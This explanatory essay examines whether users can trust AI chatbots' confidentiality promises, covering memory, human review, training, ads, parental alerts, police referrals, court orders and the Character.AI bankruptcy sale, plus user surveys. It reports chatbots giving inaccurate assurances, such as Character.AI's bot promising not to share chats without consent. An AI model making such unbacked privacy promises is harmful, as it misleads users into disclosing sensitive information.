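# Making an AI's confidentiality promises credible to users who cannot audit it

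## What is promised when an assistant says a conversation is confidential?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words should come next. Hundreds of millions of people use these assistants, and many bring them matters they would otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a close friend. Doctors and lawyers have a professional duty to keep such matters secret. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) compared the terms of five leading chatbots and concluded that their users do not yet have any similar protection.

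An assistant's provider is the company that runs the model and its servers. An operator, such as a clinic, a school or a toy maker, offers an assistant built on a provider's model. Either can make a confidentiality promise, which is a statement that nobody will keep, use or pass on what a user says beyond stated limits. Much of the promise's meaning depends on those limits. "We do not sell your data" and "no employee will read this" are both confidentiality promises, but a company that has made only the first can let employees read conversations without breaking it.

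Two users might each tell an assistant, "I stopped taking my tablets three weeks ago," and then ask, "Will you tell anyone?" One is a 14-year-old whose chatbot account is linked to a parent's account. The other is a patient whose clinic offers the assistant for questions between appointments. The 14-year-old probably has a parent in mind, and the patient perhaps an insurer or an employer, but neither is likely to be thinking of a contractor who grades chatbot answers.

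### Where the sentence goes

A model receives only the text that the service places in its input. The app sends the sentence about the tablets to the provider's servers, where software combines it with the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or operator that the user usually does not see. The model generates a reply from this combined text. The software supplies the conversation again for the next reply, because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next.

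Some services also store notes about a user and feed them to the model in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a note when the user asks it to remember a detail, and can also save useful context without being asked. These notes are stored separately from the chat, so a note such as "has stopped taking medication" can remain after the user deletes the chat. To remove the fact, the user has to delete the note, the original chat and any file that repeats it, and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted note for up to 30 days.

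Chat-history recall lets an assistant use earlier conversations in a new one without a saved note. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?* says that when this feature is on, relevant information from past chats may enter new ones. A background process selects that information. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* calls the process "dreaming" and dates it to April 2025. The model in a later chat therefore receives extracts that other software has chosen rather than the full archive. The user can open a summary of remembered information, but it may omit details.

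A model normally cannot see the logs its provider keeps of conversations. Under the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), a ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless the company needs it for security or legal reasons or has already detached it from the account to use in improving its models. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default. If the user turns off "Keep Activity", Google keeps new chats for 72 hours.

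Some conversations reach human readers. Google's reviewers, including staff of outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside firm, but a name, an employer or a rare diagnosis in the text can still identify the writer. Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. As Christakis observes, users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has opened a particular chat. The model has no access to that information either.

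The provider may also use the sentence to train later models. Training happens in periodic runs, away from live conversations, so a model does not learn a secret from one user and repeat it to the next a minute later. The risk is that a later model memorises the sentence, since researchers have extracted long passages of training text from finished models. Christakis cautions that the most striking recent results concern published books and can take a great many attempts, and that publicly documented leaks of private chats by this route appear limited. Opting out applies only to future training. Once a training run has used the sentence, no setting reliably removes its influence, and the resulting model contains no list of the conversations used to train it.

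OpenAI runs ads on systems separate from the chat model, and by default the model cannot see which ads appear below its answers, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ad system can use the current conversation and, when the relevant settings are on, past chats and memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and it does not place ads near conversations about personal health. Christakis found no clear commitment never to use health conversations to build a profile, which would be a broader promise than keeping ads away from them.

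The last category is connected apps, such as e-mail, calendars, maps and other services that the assistant can consult or act through. Here the model does see what it sends and what comes back. The receiving service's own terms govern what it then stores, and deleting a Gemini chat does not delete the copy held there.

The model has access to the current conversation, the notes and extracts that the service adds to it, and its own exchanges with connected apps, but not to the logs, the review queue, the training set or the advertising system, where strangers and other systems get at what the user wrote. An assistant that answers "No, I won't tell anyone" may therefore describe its own conduct in the chat correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the user's words.

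### Whose promise it is

An answer to "Will you tell anyone?" can come from what the model says, the operator's notice, the provider's policy or the system's design. Who is responsible for the answer depends on its source.

The promise a user sees most directly is the model's own statement, which may not bind anyone. The model generates it by prediction, without access to the logs or authority over the staff who can open them, and no employee has approved it. Providers also disclaim the accuracy of such statements in advance. OpenAI writes in its privacy policy, "You should not rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models," and Google warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual. A court might still hold a company to what its assistant told a customer, since a disclaimer does not settle the law, but a user deciding whether to keep typing cannot count on that.

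On 23 February 2026 Christakis asked the five chatbots in his study how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer chat would reach other users. All five replies began by describing the risk as very low or negligible, then acknowledged that training could spread the ideas and recommended precautions, such as opting out, using a private mode or disguising the idea. Christakis treats the replies as evidence of what users are told, not of what providers do, because language models give unreliable accounts of their own data practices. Claude's reply did include specific, checkable details about dates, retention periods and settings. But even when a model repeats its provider's policy correctly, the assurance depends on the policy.

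If a clinic, as the operator, writes on its website that conversations stay between the patient and the care team, the patient knows which organisation to hold responsible. But the clinic can keep that promise only if its contract and settings with the provider allow it to. Separate customer agreements, rather than OpenAI's privacy policy, govern all content that OpenAI processes for business customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations, OpenAI turns off its newer memory feature by default, but an administrator can make it available. The BAA, the agreement under which a US health organisation lets a contractor handle patient data, does not cover that feature, and OpenAI tells members not to enter patient information while using it. This guidance is for the organisation's members, not its patients, but it shows how one administrative choice can make an accurate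 notice inaccurate.

A provider's policy is public, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can require the company to follow it. But the company can also rewrite it. Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless users submitted feedback; it then made training the default. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort", and in February 2026 the company began testing ads. Neither change broke a promise, because neither company had promised to keep its earlier position.

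If a service never writes a conversation to disk, or encrypts it with a key that only the user holds, its staff cannot read a stored copy even if its policy later allows them to. Christakis calls this "constraint-based" privacy, as opposed to "promise-based" privacy, and finds that the protections of consumer chatbots are overwhelmingly promise-based.

### What the providers' terms permit

Christakis examined the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. He grouped his findings by four boundaries a conversation may cross inside the provider: training, human review, advertising and operational sharing.

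| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | Limits or costs of opting out | Retention after review or flagging | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | One thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training | No separate period stated | US test on the Free and Go plans, personalised by default |
| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also ends ordinary chat history | Up to 3 years, even after deletion | None |
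| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | Flagged chats may still serve safety work | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, 7 for their safety scores | None |
| Grok | On by default | Same feedback exception as ChatGPT | No separate period stated | None disclosed, but it operates within an ad-funded platform |
| DeepSeek | Permitted, default unclear | Route and effect unclear | No separate period stated | None disclosed |

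All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google gives a prominent warning in plain words, and its current wording is much the same: "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see." Christakis praises the candour but does not accept the warning as a substitute for protection, because it leaves the risk with users while the product still encourages them to disclose information.

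Operational sharing is the boundary users are least likely to have heard of. All five providers make some form of "no sale" commitment, and Christakis considers these commitments genuine. But a provider that sells no data still passes it to cloud hosts, analytics firms, support desks and safety contractors. Contracts typically forbid these firms from using the data for their own purposes, and some of their work protects users. The providers' policies list categories of recipient but not which of them can read the text of a chat. Christakis names memory as an emerging fifth boundary and leaves it for later work. He is concerned that a service can use hundreds of conversations to assemble a profile that the user may not fully see or know how to delete.

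*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an earlier study by King, Klyman and colleagues, reached similar results with a different sample. It coded 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies train on consumer chats by default, counting Anthropic's later switch to that default. The evidence for Amazon is thinner, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the study relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chat data with no fixed end date. Business customers generally had their data excluded from training unless they chose otherwise, while private users had to seek out that exclusion themselves.

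The companies had different policies on children. Anthropic accepted no users under 18. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and described no separate treatment for minors, so King and colleagues infer that both probably trained on minors' chats by default. The section on children in OpenAI's May 2026 policy also does not exclude their chats from training.

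King and colleagues also found essential facts scattered across secondary pages, and had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. The terms have changed since both studies. OpenAI's ad test began in the United States, and by October 2026 the company described a gradual rollout in "select regions". Its May 2026 policy lets advertisers send OpenAI data about users, such as purchases. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* notes that the policy does not name the marketing partners who receive data from OpenAI. Google's position has changed less. It still does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promises to tell users if that changes.

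Both studies use documents to establish what companies permit themselves to do. Christakis expressly does not claim to audit what happens inside the companies' systems. A provider may read far fewer chats than its terms allow, or it could breach those terms without leaving any sign in the documents.

### When a promise is credible

A promise is credible when the listener has good reason to believe it, because breaking it would harm whoever made it, could be detected, or is impossible. Credibility is separate from honesty, since a provider may intend to follow its whole policy, and do so, while giving users no reason to believe this beyond its reputation. An assistant's kind tone may also lead a user to trust it without giving them a good reason to.

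Lack of skill is only part of the reason lay users cannot audit a confidentiality promise. They also cannot inspect the servers, read the system prompt or see who has opened a record. When a user presses "delete", the chat vanishes from the screen whether or not a copy survives elsewhere. Users could not notice most breaches of confidence, and if an awkward fact did surface later, they could seldom trace it back to the chat. An expert at the same keyboard would face most of these limits too, but could read the policies, which takes time and legal knowledge that a 14-year-old or a sick person is unlikely to have.

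The assistant would claim too much if it answered either user's question, "Will you tell anyone?", with a flat "no". On ChatGPT, a parent with a linked account can manage certain settings, including memory controls, and OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects a serious safety concern. The 14-year-old can at least find this in a public document, but the patient has less information available. Christakis's study excludes both minors and medical deployments, and a provider's consumer policy may not apply to a clinic's assistant. The terms that do apply are in a contract between the clinic and the provider, which the patient has probably never seen.

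## Who can be told what a user said?

Besides a provider's staff and contractors, four kinds of outsider may learn what a user typed: parents, the police, the parties to a court case, and a company that buys the records. OpenAI decides under its own rules when to alert a parent or contact the police. A court can override those rules, and they may not bind a company that buys the records.

### Parents

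OpenAI introduced linked parent accounts for ChatGPT in September 2025 and offers those parents "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced extra notifications about eating disorders and launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and filters for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it rates.

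OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent (Brinsa, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, 2026). The parent gets a warning but not the conversation. This spares the teenager some embarrassment at home, but a stranger at OpenAI may read the chat even if the parent is never contacted.

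In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested the alerts and published the results in a report, *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers set up four teen accounts, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. They registered every user as 13, linked each account to a parent account and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October they used each account to ask the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for every question. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

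The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended. The Irish account later received a second warning, during a round of follow-up questions. None of the four accounts received a warning about eating disorders.

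Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the group's summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Half the parents were notified, so the summary makes sense only if it counts conversations. The 120 opening questions and many follow-ups produced three alerts. The 41% in the headline is the share of first answers that the researchers judged harmful. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

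The test used one account per country, so it cannot show whether the country affected the alerts. The alerts may have varied because reviewers disagreed, or because the software scored similar conversations differently. As Brinsa points out, nobody outside OpenAI can see which conversations reached a reviewer.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. The British and Irish results do not fit this explanation well, since those accounts were also new. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed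 the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

The system may not cover teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI says it can estimate age from how someone uses ChatGPT, but the institute's test accounts, which were registered as adults, never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

The 14-year-old who has stopped taking tablets therefore cannot tell from the published rules whether a parent will be told. Stopping a medicine might or might not count as a sign of self-harm, and the tests suggest that even an explicit statement about suicide can produce an alert on one account and none on another. A parent who receives no alert also cannot conclude that nothing is wrong.

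### How many alerts would be right?

The October test could detect only missed alerts, because every question in it concerned a dangerous subject. A detector can also raise false alarms, and these can outnumber correct alarms even when the detector is good. A made-up example shows why, using figures that do not describe ChatGPT.

Suppose teenagers have 1,000,000 conversations with an assistant, and 1,000 of these involve acute danger. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

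| | Acute danger | No acute danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, 900 involve acute danger, so about 8% of the alerts are correct. The detector rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are 999 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% while the detector still caught the same share of dangerous conversations.

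Human review can improve on this. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones, parents receive 810 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so about 62% are right. But the reviewers also dismiss the flags for 90 teenagers in danger, in addition to the 100 the software missed, and they read nearly 10,000 private conversations in which nobody was in acute danger. Much of the privacy that teenagers would have lost to their families is lost to the company instead.

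The chance of a false flag also grows with each conversation. If each harmless conversation carries an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a teenager who has 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one. In practice the errors would not be independent, because someone who writes dark fiction might trigger the detector repeatedly while most teenagers never would.

Alerts may still be worthwhile despite these figures. If an alert is right 8% of the time, a flagged conversation is still about 80 times more likely than average to involve acute danger. Parents would have eleven unnecessary talks for each necessary one, and many would accept this if the necessary one might prevent a suicide. Sending a warning without the transcript limits the harm of an unnecessary talk. Mike Morgan, a lawyer whose firm represented a teenager in a lawsuit described below, says that a 15-year-old may type things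 into a chatbot that he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend. If so, the chat may be the only place where the danger shows.

The same observation also supports the case against alerts. Teenagers may confide in a chatbot because they expect no adult to hear, and those who learn that a parent may be told could stop confiding in it. The alert system would then lose the disclosures it depends on, and the teenager would lose whatever good advice the chatbot gave. A false alarm could also seriously harm a teenager whose home is violent or whose secret is something the parent would punish. The Youth AI Safety Institute adds that guardrails which often fail can give parents false confidence.

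Neither test measured how many teenagers an alert system would silence, which is a central question in this dispute. The case for alerts is stronger for an explicit statement of suicidal intent that a trained person has checked than for a broad category such as "sensitive topics", where danger is rarer and more of the alerts are false. However, the tested system often failed to pass on explicit statements.

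### Police

OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and its staff can review them. OpenAI may go to the police when these reviewers judge that a user poses an "imminent and credible" danger to other people, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The rule does not require OpenAI to make a report.

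In one case, a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI. The FBI told the local police, who identified the woman and found that the man had been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. This is a fairly clear case for reporting because the police also had evidence outside the chats.

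In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia over violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet the company's threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible. Staff could now refer a user to the police even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company said it would have referred this account under the new criteria.

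OpenAI changed how it applied the rule more than it changed the public wording. In August 2026 TechSpot still reported a test of imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI might now send the police a conversation that it would have kept inside the company in 2025. Users could not have learned from that phrase how OpenAI applied it in either year.

Lawsuits are likely to push the threshold lower. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), co-written by Christakis, notes that the Tumbler Ridge wrongful-death suits, filed in California in April 2026, depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known. A provider that expects to be sued for staying silent but seldom for reporting too much has a reason to report more. By the arithmetic above, a lower threshold catches more real threats and also sends the police to more people who were venting, joking or writing a story. A mistaken police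 visit can do more damage than an awkward talk with a parent. A provider that cannot read the chats, as Meta says of its new sealed mode in WhatsApp, cannot refer them in this way, though automatic checks can still run inside the sealed hardware.

Police can also approach the company themselves. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government and law-enforcement requests, over four times as many as in the same period a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its users. The company has not said how often it makes reports on its own initiative, so outsiders cannot compare the two routes. Often the police do not need the company, because they can search the user's phone.

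### Courts

In 2025 a court stopped OpenAI from keeping a promise about deletion. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that users had got ChatGPT to reproduce their articles. On 13 May Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode the company's 30-day limit for removing deleted chats. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order.

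The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold records it had already set aside. In January 2026 the same court confirmed that OpenAI must give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

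OpenAI had resisted the order, so this episode doesn't suggest that its promise to delete was insincere. But even a sincere promise covers only what the company will choose to do, and here a court made the choice. When a user deleted a chat in June 2025, a copy stayed on a server because of a lawsuit over newspaper articles to which the user was not a party. If OpenAI had never stored the chats, it would have had no old copies to preserve.

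Courts can also obtain chats from the user. In 2023 a teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including an October 2024 conversation in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. All four denied his claims, and Morgan, the lawyer quoted above, says the messages did not affect the outcome.

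TechSpot draws this case from a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher because much of the evidence lawyers and police collect never becomes public.

A protection called privilege often lets a person refuse to hand over conversations with a lawyer or therapist as evidence, but it generally does not cover chats with an AI assistant. In February 2026, two federal courts considered how far a related protection for legal preparation extends and reached different results on different facts.

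In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant in a fraud case had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, in Manhattan, held that the prosecution could use them. Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to disclose users' data to third parties, including the authorities. Rakoff concluded that the defendant could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over records of her work with ChatGPT. He treated ChatGPT as a tool she had used to prepare her case, and rejected the idea that typing into it amounted to giving her work to an opponent.

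Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither concerned medical secrets. But the reasoning in *Heppner* matters beyond legal advice because it gives a provider's terms an effect the provider may not have intended. Anthropic's policy could count against the user simply because it reserved the right to disclose, even if Anthropic never disclosed anything. The patient using the clinic's assistant may be in a better position, since a clinic has its own duties and a different contract, but these cases do not decide this.

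### The buyer of a failed company

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to invented characters, some presented as a "therapist" or a "physician". Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put the platform up for sale, including users' chat histories. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data link each chat to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

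The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court for permission to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and that the company named Octave Advisors, an investment firm. Until then, users could not have found out who was trying to buy their conversations.

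*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the terms of the signed contract, which is in the public court file as Docket No. 179. The sale depended on a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI made statements in the contract about privacy consents, age checks and minors, but these lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for after the sale, and the court order was not to impose any duties the buyer had not agreed to.

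The auction raised the price. Character.AI announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The sale is not yet final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale at the end of the month.

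In its announcement, the company disputes that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running, and the records move with it so that users can still open their accounts and old chats. This is a reasonable point, since many users would not want to lose them. The company also says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data, which meets part of the states' objection.

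However, the exclusion may miss many chats written by minors. According to the states, Character.AI did not check ages properly between 2022 and 2025, when minors were using the app, so Brinsa expects that much of the children's data is in accounts labelled as adult. A promise to leave out under-18 accounts also does not clearly cover chats that someone wrote at 15 if they have since turned 18. The states had asked for broader protection, covering chats that users wrote as minors and sensitive chats from people of any age.

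Users had received conflicting assurances long before the auction. The company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed that information to be transferred if the company was bought. The chatbot promised more than the policy did. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing in which the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quotes the chatbot's answer to a question about privacy: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The chatbot had no power to keep that promise, and the contract provided for the chats to be transferred without users' consent.

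Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far an old privacy policy still applies after a sale. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley in October that the existing policy would bind a buyer until users consented to a change. The attorneys general read the contract that followed as freeing the buyer from the policy and from users' requests to delete their data. They argue that consumer protection law forbids this, even in bankruptcy, and that federal law also bars companies from sharing data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, regards bankruptcy as a way for companies to escape their privacy obligations without consequences.

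The judge can still attach conditions. On 17 November he ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer who advises the court on the sale of personal data. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, credits Oregon's attorney general with securing the appointment. The ombudsman can examine the terms on users' behalf, which users could not arrange for themselves, but only after they have written the chats.

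A company can also change its promise without a court or a new owner. Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The US Trustee asked it to show what earlier versions had told users about a sale, and how it had announced the changes. Users who had joined years before may have agreed to different terms, and they had no reason to reread the policy that summer. Saubestre proposes, as a minimum, that users must opt in before a seller hands their data to a buyer. Users would then decide knowing who wants their records, which nobody could have told them when they signed up.

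## What do lay users, including children and patients, believe happens to their chats?

What people tell an assistant depends on what they think happens to their chats, and few of them know the terms described above. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) asked 267 American chatbot users to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement was 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data, 2.38 for reviewing privacy policies, and 1.98 for being confident that chatbots treat personal data securely and responsibly. The researchers recruited through social media and friends, and their sample was younger and better educated than the US population. The survey also measured how informed people felt rather than what they knew, and someone who feels badly informed may still guess correctly what happens to their chats.

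*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what users know. It surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, all but one of whom had used ChatGPT. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a settings screen and asked what each control would do.

### Deleting a chat and opting out of training

For the button "Delete all chats", participants chose when, if ever, each of three results would follow.

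| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Weeks to years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to my chats | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| My chats are permanently deleted | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model loses what it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

Three-quarters of respondents believed that permanent deletion is immediate, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days, and Google keeps reviewed chats far longer. The 5% who answered "never" were too pessimistic about ordinary practice, though they would have been closer to the truth than the majority about a ChatGPT conversation deleted in June 2025, when a court order required OpenAI to keep it.

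About 43% of participants wrongly believed that the model itself would forget within days. Some made the same mistake about the switch that stops a company training on their chats. While 54% correctly said that it affects only future training, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. Removing one person's influence would mean retraining the model from scratch, which no company could afford to do for every request. Malki and colleagues found no widespread commercial use of the experimental techniques that might avoid this.

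These errors matter because people rely on the delete button. It was the most common precaution in the survey, used by 31% of participants. Only 7% had opted out of training, and 71% had not known that they could. The mock-ups did not belong to a real company, so the right answer about timing depends on the provider, but the right answer about training is the same for every provider.

### What the assistant remembers

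Memory features confuse people in a different way. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Several believed that it ends with the chat window. One said that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues." This is true of chatbots without a memory feature, and was once true of ChatGPT, but when saved memory or chat-history recall is on, a new chat can draw on earlier ones.

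Other participants believed that remembering a fact means adding it to the training data, from which it might reach strangers. In fact, memory and training have separate settings, so turning off either one leaves the other running. A third group guessed that the system picks out and summarises points worth keeping, which is roughly right. Others said they had no idea, and one participant who did AI research had never used the feature. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each belief is, but they show errors in both directions. People have a reason to say more if they think the window wipes the memory, and less if they think every note goes into training.

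People may think even less about what happens to their chats when the assistant is part of another product. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most pictured Copilot as a kind of search engine. Participants were largely unconcerned about their data unless it was used for advertising, and none asked Copilot what would happen to it. Many gave as much detail as they could because they expected fuller requests to get better answers. One participant did not realise that asking for halal restaurants could reveal her religion until the interviewer raised privacy.

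The tasks were harmless, so we can't infer much from this calm about how the same people would treat a medical secret. But the halal example shows that people can disclose a fact without stating it. For example, a patient who asks for a week of low-potassium recipes has probably revealed something about their kidneys.

### Who else can read it

Malki and colleagues also described ten events to their participants and asked whether each was possible and whether they had heard of it before. 91% thought company staff could read a user's chats, but only 40% had heard of this. For the police using chats as evidence, the figures were 93% and 46%. Most people therefore had not considered that someone could read their chats until a researcher mentioned it, rather than falsely believing that nobody could. The possibility cannot have influenced what they had typed before then.

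The participants' worries did not match the providers' terms very well. About half (52%) were quite or very concerned about a company selling insights from health chats to advertisers, compared with a quarter for staff reading chats and 29% for the police. All five providers in Christakis's study permit human review and, at least on paper, restrict the sale of data.

People confide in chatbots even when they doubt their chats will stay private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, their agreement that their chats would stay private averaged 40. About 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and about 27% had used it for mental health support.

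Each participant then rated the appropriateness of 30 invented cases in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven details at random, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company made no detectable difference. People objected slightly less when someone had asked for their consent in advance or removed identifying details. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the rating by about four points out of 100.

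This doesn't necessarily mean that a clinic's good name will do little to reassure its patients, because the experiment concerned a hospital that obtained chats from elsewhere, not patients choosing to write to their own clinic. Seeing thirty similar cases in a row may also have made people pay less attention to any one detail.

### Patients and medical secrecy

The most consequential mistake some patients make is to believe that health privacy law protects their chats. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 American adults who used general chatbots to support their mental health. Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered these conversations. One had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which she had clicked to accept, contained the same promise.

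HIPAA applies to particular health organisations and their contractors, and most chatbot services are neither. It can cover a clinic's assistant if the right agreement is in place, so a patient who believes HIPAA protects their chats may be right about that assistant but wrong about a chatbot app on the same phone. Patients could easily expect the same protection from both, especially if both answer in the same manner.

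The mere mention of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, reassures some users. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, 34% of older adults believe that regulations will safeguard anything they enter into an AI tool labelled "HIPAA compliant". More than half (57%) are unsure who will have access to their health information once they enter it.

Larger surveys confirm that worried people share medical information anyway. KFF, a health policy research group, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among people who used AI for health information, 41% had uploaded personal material such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had shared such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) surveyed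 3,488 adults in June and reports that people who use chatbots for health are split on whether they feel comfortable sharing personal health information with them.

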